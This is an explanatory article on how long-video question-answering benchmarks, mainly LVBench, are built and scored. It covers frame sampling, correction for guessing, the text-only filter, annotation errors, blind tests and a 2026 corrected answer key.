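# Long-video question answering benchmarks: how LVBench and others are built, and what their scores show

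## What a long-video question test asks of a model

A long-video benchmark is a fixed set of videos with questions and an answer key. Most of the videos are over ten minutes long, and they often run over an hour. Researchers use the benchmark to measure how well an AI model understands footage as long as a film, a football match or a lecture. *LVBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024), which AI companies still cite, has 1,549 questions about 103 YouTube videos that average 4,101 seconds, or about 68 minutes.

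For each question, a program gives the model the video (or as much of it as fits), the question, and four lettered options. One option is correct, and the others are distractors, which are wrong answers that the annotators wrote to look plausible. In LVBench, the prompt includes an instruction to reply with only a letter. The score is the share of replies that match the answer key. Other benchmarks offer five options. *EgoSchema* (Mangalam, Akshkulakov and Malik, 2023), a benchmark of three-minute clips from body-worn cameras, uses multiple choice because the standard automatic measures for marking free-form answers have well-known flaws.

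Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the document published alongside that model, lists a score of 85.4% on LVBench, and Wang and colleagues measured people at 94.4%. The model may follow an hour of video nearly as well as a person does, but the score alone can't establish that. A model can also choose the right option by finding the one short clip that contains the answer, or by using clues in the wording of the question and options.

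### How a model "watches"

Models of this kind usually take in a video as a series of still images. Software first selects these frames, either a fixed number, such as 32, or at a fixed rate, such as one per second. This step is called frame sampling. Each frame is then converted into tokens, the small units a language model uses to process both text and images. The model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once.

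A model sees only the frames sampled from the video. If *n* frames are spread evenly over a video of *T* seconds, they lie *T*/*n* seconds apart. If the clue to a question lasts *d* seconds and begins at a random moment, the probability that at least one frame lands inside it is *d* divided by that gap, or 1 if the clue is longer than the gap. LVBench's average video lasts 4,101 seconds, so 32 frames lie about 128 seconds apart and include a ten-second clue about 8% of the time (10 ÷ 128). In the other 92% of cases, no frame shows the clue, and even a capable model can only guess or infer the answer from the surrounding frames.

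| Frames from a 4,101-second video | Gap between frames | Chance of catching a ten-second clue | Tokens at 70 per frame | Tokens at 280 per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n/a | 0.2% | 70 | 280 |
| 32 | 128 s | 8% | 2,240 | 8,960 |
| 96 | 43 s | 23% | 6,720 | 26,880 |
| 4,101 (one per second) | 1 s | 100% | 287,070 | 1,148,280 |

The token figures come from Google's *Media resolution*, the documentation for its Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models. A video frame takes 70 tokens by default and 280 at high resolution, which Google recommends when the model must read dense text or small details. Gemini 3.7 Flash has a context window of up to a million tokens. One frame per second fits easily at the default setting, even with the soundtrack, which adds 25 tokens per second, or about 103,000 for the whole video. At high resolution, the same frames exceed the window. Google's guide to video input gives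 the limit for a million-token window as about three hours of video at low resolution and one hour at high. Fitting a longer video requires fewer frames or coarser ones.

Sampling a video at one frame per second still misses some of it. An event that lasts half a second falls between two frames half the time, and Google warns that fast action may lose detail at this rate.

Wang and colleagues used both kinds of sampling. Models that accept only images or short clips received a fixed number of frames, such as 32 or 96. Models that support long video received one frame per second, or fewer if the video was too long for them. Two scores in the same LVBench table can therefore come from inputs whose frame counts differ by a factor of a hundred. The researchers also varied the number of frames for three strong models. Accuracy rose modestly from one frame to eight, then jumped between 50 frames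 and one per second. They interpret the jump as a sign that the questions involve complex, long-range dependencies. The arithmetic above suggests a simpler explanation that fits equally well. With 50 frames, the frames are 82 seconds apart and the model misses most short clues, while at one frame per second it misses hardly any. Accuracy would jump about as much if every question depended on a single ten-second clip.

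Some newer systems don't sample the whole video in advance. Google's guide describes an "agentic" mode in which the model moves along the timeline and loads only the parts it selects, using up to 88% fewer tokens on long footage. A system that repeatedly chooses which parts of a video to inspect is a search agent, and it is limited less by the size of its context window than by how well it searches.

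### Chance level and the correction for guessing

Chance level is the accuracy a model would get by guessing at random, which is 25% with four options and 20% with five. LVBench questions have four options, so a score of 30% is only slightly better than guessing.

The usual correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. If it knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest with four options, its score is *k* + 0.25 × (1 − *k*). Solving for *k* and writing everything in percent gives

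corrected score = (score − chance) / (100 − chance), as a fraction of 1.

Corrected for guessing, Gemini 3.7 Flash's score of 85.4% on LVBench becomes (85.4 − 25) / (100 − 25), or about 81%. The human score of 94.4% becomes about 93%, so the gap between them grows from nine points to twelve.

Scores can also fall below chance. TimeChat, one of the older models that Wang and colleagues tested, scored 22.3%, which is 2.7 points below chance, a little more than bad luck usually explains on 1,549 questions. Models also lose points when they ignore the format. Gemini 1.5 Pro replied with something other than one of the four options 20.9% of the time, such as saying that none was correct, and every such reply counts as wrong. Two of the tested models leaned heavily toward option A. A model that always picks A scores the share of questions whose correct option is A.

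Chance also makes models harder to compare. With 1,549 questions, a score near 85% has a margin of error of roughly two points either way, and probably more, since each video has about fifteen questions. Google DeepMind lists 84.2% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, the predecessor of the model that scored 85.4%. That difference alone is weak evidence that the newer model is better.

The correction only accounts for blind guessing. If the wording lets a model rule out two of the four options every time without the video, it will score about 50% by guessing between the other two. Its corrected score will be about 33%, as if it knew a third of the answers. To detect this, researchers have to test the model without the video.

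### The length of a video is not the length of the evidence

A question about a long video may take only a few seconds of footage to answer, such as what number is on a runner's shirt in a three-hour race. To measure how much footage a question requires, Mangalam and colleagues proposed the temporal certificate, the smallest set of clips from the video that is both necessary and sufficient to convince a person that the marked answer is correct, without watching the rest. The certificate length is the total duration of those clips. To keep the measurement manageable, they set a minimum certificate length of 0.1 seconds and count two clips less than five seconds apart as one.

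The checker may also rely on the dataset's general rules. Mangalam and colleagues give the example of a ten-second clip of skiing in a dataset where every clip belongs to exactly one of 400 actions. Because of that rule, the checker needs to see only a fraction of a second of skiing. Otherwise, the checker would have to watch all ten seconds to make sure that none of the other 399 actions occurs.

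Estimated certificates for fifteen datasets show only a weak link between the length of a clip and the length of its certificate. The most striking case is a dataset of films averaging 110 minutes, in which the passage to be found averages 4.1 seconds. The weak link is partly deliberate, because the certificate counts only the footage a person must watch once someone has found it. A question with a short certificate can still be very hard if it requires finding four seconds in 110 minutes, but that is a different sort of difficulty from following a plot.

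LVBench has a related annotation called clue duration, the shortest stretch of video a viewer needs to answer the question accurately. Annotators marked its start and end by hand. Wang and colleagues write that a clue duration may span several related events. If that span includes the gaps between events, two ten-second events forty minutes apart would have a clue duration of about forty minutes but a certificate of twenty seconds. A long clue duration therefore does not by itself show that a question requires a lot of footage.

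*WorldMM* (2025), which describes a memory system for long video, sorts LVBench's questions by how much video they require: under 30 seconds, from 30 seconds to five minutes, and over five minutes. The "long" group starts at five minutes, which is about 7% of the length of the average LVBench video.

Both measures depend on a human viewer, and a model may need much less footage. *Neptune* (2024), the paper for another long-video benchmark, tests a model instead, giving it more of the video at increasing frame rates until it answers correctly. On 129 EgoSchema questions, the model needed 1.6 frames on average, although people had needed close to 100 seconds of footage. On 129 of Neptune's own questions, it needed 5.39 frames. Some of the gap between the model and people must be luck, because the procedure stops at the first correct answer, even if it is a lucky guess. But the model probably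 does need less footage for some questions, which would mean it answers them without evidence that a person would want to see.

### Five demands a question can make

It helps to separate the things a question can require of a model:

1. Seeing the video at all. The wording of the question and its options does not give the answer away.
2. Seeing more than one frame. How a person's expression changed during an argument, for example, takes at least two.
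3. Knowing the order of events. The same frames in a different order would support a different answer.
4. Finding a short clip in hours of footage. One of the sample questions from Wang and colleagues concerns the revenue growth that a firm reported at a conference, a figure that might be on screen for a few seconds.
5. Evidence integration, which means answering from several pieces of evidence that lie far apart in the video. Counting one player's fouls over a whole match is a simple case.

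These demands don't build on one another. Answering the revenue question may require a hard search through the video, but only one frame and no understanding of the order of events.

Researchers can test the first three demands by removing information and seeing whether the score drops. A blind test gives the model the questions and options without the video, a single-frame test gives it one still image, and a shuffled-frame test gives it the frames in random order. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) use all three in *Video-Index*, and they judge a model by how far its full score exceeds the best score that any shortcut achieves. A shortcut is a way to answer correctly without the ability the question is meant to test. They point out that even a large lead rules out only the shortcuts that somebody tried.

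*Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026), a survey, reports that on EgoSchema a language model with no video scores 31.3%, where chance is 20%, and a model with a single frame scores about 51%. The same single-frame model scores 9.1% on EgoTempo, whose questions were written to be unanswerable without the whole video. That is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so the two benchmarks evidently use different scales, and the fact that the score fell matters more than how far it fell.

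Video researchers had long compared their models with a baseline that sees one frame, often the middle one or a random one. That frame may be blurred or show nothing useful, so the baseline can understate how much a single image reveals. In *Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding*, Buch, Eyzaguirre and colleagues (2022) set out to build a stronger baseline, which they called an atemporal probe. They drew on action recognition research, where a swimming pool in the background had turned out to be enough to label a clip "diving". An unaltered image model first encodes a handful of frames. A small selector, which has no information about the frames' order, then picks exactly one, and the probe chooses the answer option that best matches that frame.

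The probe did about as well as video models on two benchmarks. On MSR-VTT-MC, which uses short clips, it scored 93.2%, while the best earlier video model scored 92.1%. On NExT-QA, which was designed to test causal and temporal understanding, it scored 49.2%, against 50.4% for a video model using the same image features and 20% for chance. One well-chosen frame showing all the items was often enough to answer counting questions, which seem to require tracking things over time. Buch and colleagues then used the probe as a filter. On the NExT-QA questions that were hard for the probe, it scored 20.2%, while an existing video model scored 44.1%. So the benchmark did contain questions that needed video, but the overall score had obscured this because it included the other questions.

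*Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning* (2022), from the same month, reports a similar result with models trained on one frame per video. Those models still combined several frames to make predictions, so the result is weaker evidence about what a single image can do.

Single-frame tests are harder to interpret on long video. NExT-QA's clips last 44 seconds on average, so almost any frame shows the right scene. In LVBench's average video, a random frame has a 0.2% chance of falling within a ten-second clue. A poor score may mean that the question needs several frames, or that it needs one particular frame that the model wasn't given. Buch and colleagues' probe partly avoids this problem by choosing its frame, but only from a small sample.

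No such simple removal isolates the search for a short clip or the integration of evidence. To test these, a researcher has to know where in the video the evidence is. If the location is marked, the researcher can give a model only the relevant stretch and compare its score with its score on the whole video. The difference shows how much having to search lowers the score. To test evidence integration, the annotation must list each separate piece of evidence, so that a researcher can withhold one and check whether the model still answers correctly. LVBench's clue durations provide some of this information. A later paper, *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), adds annotations from thirty-four people who answered LVBench's questions in their own words, before seeing the answer key, and cited the window of video that their answer rested on.

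## How LVBench was assembled

Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Zhipu AI and at Tsinghua and Peking universities released LVBench in June 2024. Their paper appeared at the International Conference on Computer Vision in October 2025. How they built the benchmark largely determines which of the five demands its questions can make on a model.

### From 500 videos to 103

The team entered various search terms on YouTube and followed the site's suggestions until they had 500 videos of at least 30 minutes each. Annotators then went through this pool and kept the videos that met five criteria:

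- One or more protagonists narrate the video, appear on screen for much of it and interact with their surroundings. First-person footage can qualify too.
- The video has a complete structure and a coherent flow.
- Many small events happen in it, in chronological order, and each one runs to its end.
- The images are fairly easy to follow and not too fragmented.
- A viewer can understand the content without the sound.

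About one video in five passed, leaving 103. They average 4,101 seconds and total 117 hours. Wang and colleagues sort them into six categories: sports, documentary, event record, lifestyle, TV show and cartoon. LVBench's website, *An Extreme Long Video Understanding Benchmark*, divides these into 21 subcategories. The collection includes a Thumbelina cartoon, a series of dog acts from a talent show, a tour of Japanese food and a news broadcast.

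The rule about sound was reasonable in 2024, when most models could not process audio well. Wang and colleagues list the missing audio as a limitation. But the rule excludes lectures, podcasts and recorded meetings, where most of the information is in the speech, so a high LVBench score is weak evidence of how well a model handles them. A few questions seem to depend on sound anyway, such as one about how many "woofs" the dog Chico has.

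The other criteria probably make the videos easier to follow than a random sample of long YouTube videos. If the protagonist is on screen much of the time, even frames two minutes apart will often show that person. If events happen in chronological order, a model never has to recognize a flashback. The project's website lists everyday surveillance footage among the sources, although such footage has no narrator and often no events, so it should fail nearly every criterion. It doesn't clearly fit any of the six categories, and the abstract of the conference paper no longer mentions it.

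### Writing the questions

Wang and colleagues hired professional annotators, paid them an average of $30 per video and told them to watch the whole video before writing anything. Longer videos got more questions, at an average of 24 per hour, or about 27 for a video of average length. The pay was about $1.10 for each question and its three distractors, and it also covered more than an hour of viewing per video.

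The annotators also had four guidelines. They had to write at least one question of each type for every video, spread the questions over many events, and make each question refer to something unique. If a video contains two arguments, for example, "Why did they start arguing?" is too vague, but a question about the argument in the hallway is fine. The right and wrong options also had to match in length, form and format, so that a model could not succeed by always choosing the longest one.

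The positions of the correct options are well balanced. Each of the four letters is correct for between 24.2% and 26.6% of the questions, so a model gains almost nothing by favouring one letter. The wording is less tidy. In two questions about the news broadcast, the correct answer appears word for word under two letters, and the answer key accepts only one of them. (Other researchers published corrections to the key in 2026.)

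Some of the clue durations the annotators marked are faulty. One has "None" as its end time, and a few end before they begin. *WorldMM* left out 15 questions that had no time tag.

### The six question types

Wang and colleagues define six capabilities and label each question with one to three of them. The examples below come from the released annotation file, which contains every question and answer.

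- **Temporal grounding** questions concern a stated time, or ask when something happens. One asks what happens between 1:58 and 2:46.
- **Summarisation** questions call for a summary of the whole video. One asks how often, and in which years, Kobe Bryant was a guest on a talk show.
- **Reasoning** questions concern causes, emotions, intentions or likely future events. One asks why the heroine of a cartoon ties iron to her limbs.
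- **Entity recognition** questions require a model to identify people, places or objects and keep track of them. One asks how many sticks the same heroine puts in an incense burner.
- **Event understanding** questions concern the genre of a video, its significant events or its changes of scene. One asks how many spirits a girl rescues.
- **Key information retrieval** questions ask for a specific detail, often text on the screen. One asks which year appears in the opening caption.

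*VideoDispatch* (Xu, Ghosh and Liu, 2026), a paper about a search agent, counts the questions of each type. The shares add up to more than 100% because many questions have several labels. The last column shows the standard error, which is how much a score typically varies by chance, for a model that answers half the questions correctly.

| Type | Questions | Share of 1,549 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
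| Entity recognition | 677 | 44% | 1.9 points |
| Event understanding | 647 | 42% | 2.0 points |
| Key information retrieval | 291 | 19% | 2.9 points |
| Temporal grounding | 220 | 14% | 3.4 points |
| Reasoning | 201 | 13% | 3.5 points |
| Summarisation | 58 | 4% | 6.6 points |

An overall LVBench score therefore mostly reflects how well a model recognises people, objects and events. Summarisation, the only question type defined as requiring the whole video, accounts for one in 27 questions.

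The scores that Wang and colleagues published mostly fit the count of 58 summarisation questions. With 58 questions, every score has to be a multiple of 1/58, and this holds for 14 of the 15 models they tested. Qwen2-VL-72B, for example, scored 46.6%, which is 27 out of 58. The exception is CogVLM2-Video at 38.9%, which may be a typing error, since the nearest possible scores are 37.9% and 39.7%.

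Summarisation scores are very noisy because there are so few questions, each worth 1.7 points. Qwen2-VL-72B had the best summarisation score of the 15 models, three questions ahead of second-placed InternVL2-40B. Two models' scores would have to differ by about 18 points before luck became an unlikely explanation, though comparing the models question by question can detect smaller differences.

The labels are also a poor guide to how much of the video a question requires. The question about the rescued spirits is labelled "event understanding", but its marked clue spans the cartoon's full 64 minutes. The question about what happens between 1:58 and 2:46 is labelled both temporal grounding and summarisation, although it covers only 48 seconds. Fourteen of the 58 summarisation questions carry both labels, so up to a quarter of the questions that should cover an entire video may concern only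 part of it.

The guidelines required a question of each type for every video, but some videos lack one. The 58 summarisation questions can't cover all 103 videos, and the temporal grounding questions come from only 72. Either the annotators didn't follow the guideline or the team deleted the missing questions later. The text filter may have removed many summarisation questions, but this is a guess, based on their long, detailed options, which give a language model plenty to compare.

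### Why the annotators wrote fewer timestamp questions

Without guidance, the annotators tied most of their questions to a time range, which is an easy way to make sure that a question refers to only one scene. Wang and colleagues objected that a timestamp can make a question too easy and unfairly disadvantages models that cannot locate times in a video. For example, a search agent can jump straight to minute 23, but a model that receives 32 unlabelled frames cannot tell which of them is closest to minute 23.

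The LVBench team told annotators to use as few timestamps as possible and to identify scenes in some other way. One question is why a cat looks so happy while operating a sewing machine, and a model has to find the sewing machine before it can answer. The instruction moved questions towards the fourth demand, finding a short clip in hours of footage.

It may also have had a cost. A timestamp gives a model without the video nothing to work with, whereas the description of a scene gives it part of the story. Somebody who has never seen the cartoon can make a decent guess at what would please a cat at a sewing machine. (A boy comes home, or at any rate "the boy comes" is the correct option.)

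About 220 timestamp questions remain, and perhaps a few more, because at least one question that mentions a time lacks the label. *Temporal Grounding (trimmed)*, a derived dataset on the file-sharing site Hugging Face, pairs 219 of them with clips that contain only the marked stretch of video. Researchers can use it to measure how much having to search the video lowers a model's score. But searching matters least for these questions, because their wording already includes the time.

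### The text filter

After the annotators finished, Wang and colleagues found that language models could answer some of the questions without seeing the video. They therefore gave every question, with its options, to two language models, GLM-4 from Zhipu AI and GPT-4 from OpenAI, and deleted the questions that both answered correctly. This left the 1,549 questions in LVBench.

To show the effect, they tested two video models on the questions with and without the filter:

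| Model | Without the filter | With the filter | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 48.9% | 32.2% | 16.7 points |
| LWM | 32.7% | 25.5% | 7.2 points |

LWM fell to chance level. Wang and colleagues explain that models can often infer the answer from how well each option fits the question and how the options differ, and that stronger language models do this better. LLaVA-NeXT's language model has 34 billion parameters, and LWM's has 7 billion. The explanation is plausible, but the two models also differ in other ways, including how many frames they receive.

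#### How many questions the filter removed

The number of deleted questions has to be inferred. At 24 questions per hour, 117 hours of video would have produced about 2,800 questions. The final set has 1,549, or 13 per hour, so about 1,250 (45%) were removed at some stage.

Two other pieces of evidence fit this estimate. The question numbers in the annotation file have gaps. For the first five videos, the numbers span 133 values and 78 questions remain, or 59%, close to the 55% that the estimate predicts. In the filter test, LLaVA-NeXT's score fell from 48.9% to 32.2%. Even if it had answered every deleted question correctly, a drop that large would require an original set of at least 2,050 questions. The filter must therefore have removed at least 500, assuming that the test used the full original set.

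If the first draft had 2,800 questions, LLaVA-NeXT answered about 69% of the deleted ones correctly and LWM about 42%, both well above chance. Wang and colleagues were right that the draft contained many clues to the answers.

#### What the filter can and can't remove

The filter deletes some good questions by chance, because two models guessing at random will both choose the right option 1 time in 16 (1/4 × 1/4). If none of the 2,800 questions contained clues, the filter would delete about 175 of them, so chance can account for only a small part of the 1,250 deleted questions.

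The more serious problem is that the filter keeps a question even if one of the two models solves it. If each model has a probability *p* of choosing the right option from the wording, and the models err independently, the filter keeps the question with probability 1 − *p*².

| Probability *p* of being right without the video | Share of such questions deleted | Share kept | GPT-4's original answers: share correct among those kept |
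|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (no clues) | 6% | 94% | 20% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% | 33% |
| 70% | 49% | 51% | 41% |
| 90% | 81% | 19% | 47% |

If the wording rules out two of the four options, *p* is 50% and three out of four such questions stay in the benchmark. Two real models probably make similar mistakes and lucky guesses, so the filter would remove somewhat more questions than the table suggests. It still works well only on questions whose wording gives strong clues.

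The last column shows that the filter lowers GPT-4's score on the remaining questions, even if they are full of clues, because it deletes questions that GPT-4 answered correctly. GPT-4 scores *p*/(1 + *p*) on what remains, which for questions without clues is 20%, below chance. A new model with the same ability to use clues would still score *p*. A poor blind score from GPT-4 or GLM-4 is therefore not good evidence that the filter worked, and a blind test has to use other models. Video models that guess much as these two do would also score lower, which may partly explain why TimeChat scored slightly below chance.

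Some questions that remained after filtering look easy to guess. One asks who eats Mr. Mantis, and the options are a black mouse, a cat detective, his mantis bride and a pink mouse. Another asks how many legs the dog Bogart has, which would be an odd question about a dog with four legs, and the correct answer is three. Perhaps one of the language models refused to answer without the video, or answered four. Neither response would match the answer key, so the question would be kept.

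*Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks* (2025) classifies 140 of the 1,549 questions, or 9%, as still answerable from the text alone. Other researchers ran new blind tests in 2026. The share of such questions is likely to grow as models improve. If Wang and colleagues are right that stronger language models infer more from the wording, a 2026 model should find clues that GLM-4 and GPT-4 missed in 2024.

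The filter also covers only the first of the five demands, that a model must see the video at all. It does not screen out questions that a single frame can answer, such as the one about the year in the opening caption.

### The human score

The human score of 94.4% hides some variation between kinds of video. People did best on lifestyle videos and worst on event records:

| Category | People | InternVL2-40B | Qwen2-VL-72B |
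|---|---|---|---|
| Lifestyle | 98.4% | 41.6% | 41.0% |
| TV show | 97.2% | 32.8% | 42.0% |
| Sports | 96.3% | 43.5% | 43.0% |
| Cartoon | 95.8% | 36.4% | 38.9% |
| Documentary | 89.8% | 45.2% | 42.6% |
| Event record | 87.4% | 38.9% | 40.8% |

The two models with the best overall scores in 2024 show a different pattern. InternVL2-40B did best on documentaries, where people had their second-lowest score. This may be because language models have plenty of general knowledge, which may be more useful for documentaries than for cartoons. With so few questions per category, though, the differences between neighbouring scores could easily be due to chance.

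The human score is useful mainly as a sign that most of the questions can be answered. It is a less reliable guide to the highest score a model could reach. People missed 5.6% of the questions, or about 87, and those misses could come from inattention, ambiguous questions or errors in the answer key. A model that scored 96% would match the key more often than these people did, but it would not necessarily understand the videos better. The score also depends on how carefully people watched, and someone who can pause and rewind has an advantage over someone who sees an hour of video once. The published score is a single average, so it does not show how much people differed.

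### Disappearing videos and the licence

LVBench's annotation file identifies each video by its YouTube ID, and Wang and colleagues supply a script that downloads the videos. An uploader can delete or edit a video at any time. An edit could be worse than a deletion, because the script will still download the video without an error. If somebody trims two minutes from the start, every timestamp and clue duration for that video is wrong.

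In their paper's datasheet, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that YouTube does not guarantee the videos will remain available. They have stored copies, which they can share if the original creators give permission. LMMs-Lab also hosts a 61.8-gigabyte copy of the video files on Hugging Face. Even researchers who have all 103 videos may not be using identical files. Xu and colleagues, for example, had to convert 71 of them to another format before their software could read them reliably.

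Each video has about 15 questions, so one missing video changes a model's score by at most about a point, which is about the gap between the scores of Google DeepMind's last two Flash models. When comparing two LVBench scores to the nearest point, it is worth checking that both come from all 1,549 questions.

LVBench is licensed under CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, which lets others share and adapt the dataset if they credit it, use it non-commercially and release their version under the same terms. Wang and colleagues add that LVBench is for academic research only and prohibit commercial use "in any form". They don't own the copyright in the videos and promise to remove any that infringe somebody's rights. Companies still publish LVBench scores for the models they sell, and neither the licence summary nor the added note makes clear whether testing a commercial model counts as commercial use.

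All of LVBench's questions and correct answers are public, and Wang and colleagues recommend using the whole dataset for testing. A company that trains a model on web text could therefore include the answers in its training data by accident.

### The other LvBench

LVBench is easy to confuse with *LvBench*, which is written with a lower-case *v*. The latter is a set of questions about 100 films by Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023). They originally called it MoVQA, and Wang and colleagues cite it by that name. Both datasets have six question types and around 100 videos, and their papers appeared within about half a year of each other.

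| | LVBench (Wang and colleagues) | LvBench, earlier MoVQA (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Videos | 103 YouTube videos | 100 films |
| Questions | 1,549 | 20,061 |
| Answer options | 4 | 5 |
| Average length of video per question set | 68 minutes per video | 15.8 minutes per question |
| Subtitles | Not part of the benchmark | Available to models |
| Purpose | Testing only | Training and testing |
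| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1% | 71.5% |

The films in LvBench average 125.7 minutes, but annotators divided them into scenes, and 73% of the questions concern a single scene, which lasts 7.8 minutes on average. Only 809 questions, or 4%, cover a full film. At least two annotators worked on each film, one writing questions and the other answering them and correcting mistakes. Two more people then checked the results for a cash bonus.

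Gemini 1.5 Pro scored more than twice as high on LvBench as on LVBench, even though random guessing scores only 20% on LvBench, against 25% on LVBench. LvBench's shorter videos and subtitles probably explain much of the gap. When an "LVBench" score from 2024 or 2025 is unexpectedly high, the number of questions or answer options usually shows which benchmark it belongs to.

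## LVBench re-tested in 2026: no video, corrected answers, hidden options

Of the 15 models that Wang and colleagues tested on LVBench in 2024, Qwen2-VL-72B did best, answering 41.3% of the questions correctly. In their 2025 paper, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro leads with 67.4%. By August 2026, Google DeepMind was reporting 85.4% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Two search agents from that autumn scored a little lower. *VTree* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports 84.4% for an agent built on Gemini 3.5 Flash, and *VideoTapestry* (2026) reports 81.5% for one built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

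Part of this rise comes from how researchers feed the video to the models. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a fixed number of frames in 2024 and measured 34.7%. The comparison table that Ma and colleagues published in 2026 lists GPT-4o at 48.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro also has two scores, 67.4% and 72.0%. GPT-5.5 scores 64.3% when it answers directly, 17 points lower than it scores inside the VideoTapestry agent. An LVBench score therefore depends on both the model and how it is shown the video, and two scores for the same model can easily differ by five or ten points.

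Still, the rise from 41% to 85% is far too large for differences in set-up alone to explain, but it is harder to say what the rise consists of.

### The case that the questions need the video

Wang and colleagues' main evidence that LVBench tests vision is an experiment that varied the number of frames. Besides the jump between 50 frames and one per second, it showed that models given no frames scored close to chance. If the questions and options alone revealed many of the answers, those models should have scored higher.

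This argument is reasonable, but it only covers the models tested, and the text filter lowers the blind scores of any model that guesses like GPT-4 and GLM-4.

One of their other results fits less well. GLM4V-Plus, InternVL2-40B and Qwen2-VL-72B scored about the same on the shorter videos as on the longer ones. A fixed number of frames covers a two-hour video much more thinly than a half-hour one, so a model that relied on catching the right frame should have done worse on the longer ones. Perhaps the clues also last longer in long videos, or perhaps much of what these models scored above chance didn't depend on catching the right frame.

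### What is left without the video

Elliott Piercy, Justin Chan and Sepand Dyanatkar of OnDeck AI repeated the blind test in November 2026 with a much stronger model. Their paper, *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, covers six benchmarks. For direct answering they used Gemini 3.6 Flash, which received one frame per second, or one every two seconds if an LVBench video was too long for its context window. They also tested Gaia, the company's own agent, whose workings they keep secret.

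| What the system received on LVBench | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gaia |
|---|---|---|
| Video, question and options | 84.1% | 82.3% |
| The same, with the options in random order | 84.2% | n/a |
| The same, with options numbered instead of lettered | 83.7% | 82.0% |
| Question and options, no video | 40.4% | 38.3% |
| Question and options, with a black screen as the video | 37.6% | n/a |
| Video, but no question and no options | 24.4% | n/a |

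The blind score of 40.4% is an average of five runs, which ranged from 39.1% to 41.1%. It is 15.4 points above chance. With the video, Gemini is 59.1 points above chance, so the share of the margin that survives without the video is

(40.4 − 25) / (84.1 − 25) = 15.4 / 59.1 ≈ 26%.

About three quarters of the margin therefore does depend on the video. That's a decent result for LVBench, and a better one than EgoSchema gets:

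| Benchmark | Chance level | No video | With video | Share of the margin that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoSchema | 20.0% | 47.6% | 80.6% | 46% |
| QBench-Video | 37.3% | 49.4% | 74.7% | 32% |
| NExT-QA | 20.0% | 40.3% | 86.7% | 30% |
| LVBench | 25.0% | 40.4% | 84.1% | 26% |
| Video-MME v2 | 12.8% | 26.7% | 68.2% | 25% |
| Perception Test | 31.6% | 37.8% | 82.6% | 12% |

(The odd chance levels come from benchmarks that mix questions with different numbers of options.)

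The black-screen test checks whether the blind score is an artefact of asking about a missing video. Gemini received a silent black video as long as the original and scored 37.6%. This differs from the no-video score by 2.8 points, more than the variation between runs, so the setup of a blind test matters slightly, but not enough to change the overall conclusion. Song and colleagues independently measured a blind score of 37.3% on LVBench in *Video-Index*.

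Piercy and colleagues also tried five rules that use no model. These pick the option that shares the most words with the question, the longest option, the shortest, the one least like the others, or the one most like the others. They report the best rule's score on each benchmark, which slightly overstates how well the rules work. On LVBench, that score was 29.2%. Random guessing on 1,549 questions would typically score within about one point of 25%, so the options contain a real but small pattern. The instruction to make right and wrong options alike in length and form seems to have mostly worked. Gemini's other eleven points above chance must come from the meaning of the words or from its general knowledge.

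Some of the questions that Gemini answered correctly without the video are general knowledge. One asks what colour of coat Melania Trump wore to a meeting in Helsinki (yellow). Another asks which floor the Shibuya Sky observation deck is on, which any Tokyo guidebook might mention. A third concerns the film director Bong Joon Ho and an older man who receives a standing ovation during a speech. Without the video, Gemini got wrong a question about which instruments are on stage before the actors come on. The wording gives no clue, and a harp, a bass, a piano and a drum kit are all plausible.

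The blind test measures how many questions Gemini can answer from the text alone, not how it answers them when it also has the video. It therefore doesn't show that a quarter of Gemini's margin comes from shortcuts whenever it takes the test. With the video, Gemini may well look up the colour of the coat in the footage. Nor does Gemini always repeat its correct blind answers when it has the video. Asked how many hostesses appear in one programme, it answered correctly without the video and incorrectly with it.

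### Why the blind scores disagree

Wang and colleagues found accuracy close to 25% without the video, while Piercy and colleagues found 40% on the same questions. The difference probably has several causes.

The most obvious explanation is that the newer model is better at inferring answers from the options. A model from 2026 also knows more about the world, and the question about Shibuya Sky requires only that kind of knowledge.

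Prompting and scoring can also affect a model's score without the video. A model asked about a missing video may refuse to answer, and a refusal counts as wrong. If a model could work out 40% of the answers from the text but replied outside the four options a fifth of the time, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did even with the video, its blind score would be about 32%. Piercy and colleagues found an extreme case on QBench-Video, a benchmark about picture quality. Its own scoring program gave a blind run 17.3%. Most of the replies were letters in brackets, which the program does not accept. When a language model extracted the chosen letter from each reply, the same run scored 50.8%.

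The last possibility is that Gemini saw LVBench's public answers in training. Nobody outside Google can check what was in its training data, and Piercy and colleagues make no claim that it memorised anything. Gemini did just as well when the options were shuffled, which rules out the simplest kind of memorisation, where a model remembers that the answer to a certain question is C. It could still have memorised the text of the answers. The corrected answer key that Piercy and colleagues published with their paper provides another way to examine this possibility.

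### The corrected answer key

OnDeck AI had 34 annotators from an outside firm re-answer all 1,549 questions. They wrote their own answers and marked the evidence for them before seeing the published ones. They then chose the existing option that matched their own answer, if there was one.

The annotators judged 19 questions unanswerable, which left 1,530. They changed 466 of these, or 30%, many in more than one way. They edited the question in 137 cases and the distractors in 356, and the correct answer changed in 313. The claim that 20.5% of LVBench's key needed correcting comes from those 313.

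Only some of the 313 corrections are clear-cut errors in the answer key. In 94 cases, or about 6% of the 1,530, the annotators decided that a different one of the original options was right. In the other 219, the new correct answer is an option whose text the firm rewrote. Some of those rewrites must fix real mistakes, but others may only make a clumsy answer more precise.

Six per cent is close to the 5.6% of questions that people missed in Wang and colleagues' test. If these were largely the same questions, errors in the answer key would explain most of the misses. This is a guess, because nobody has published the human answers question by question.

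The corrections changed the scores very little:

| Test, on the 1,530 answerable questions | Published key | Corrected key |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 84.1% | 84.9% |
| Gaia | 82.2% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, no video | 40.7% | 41.8% |
| Gaia, no video | 38.4% | 39.7% |

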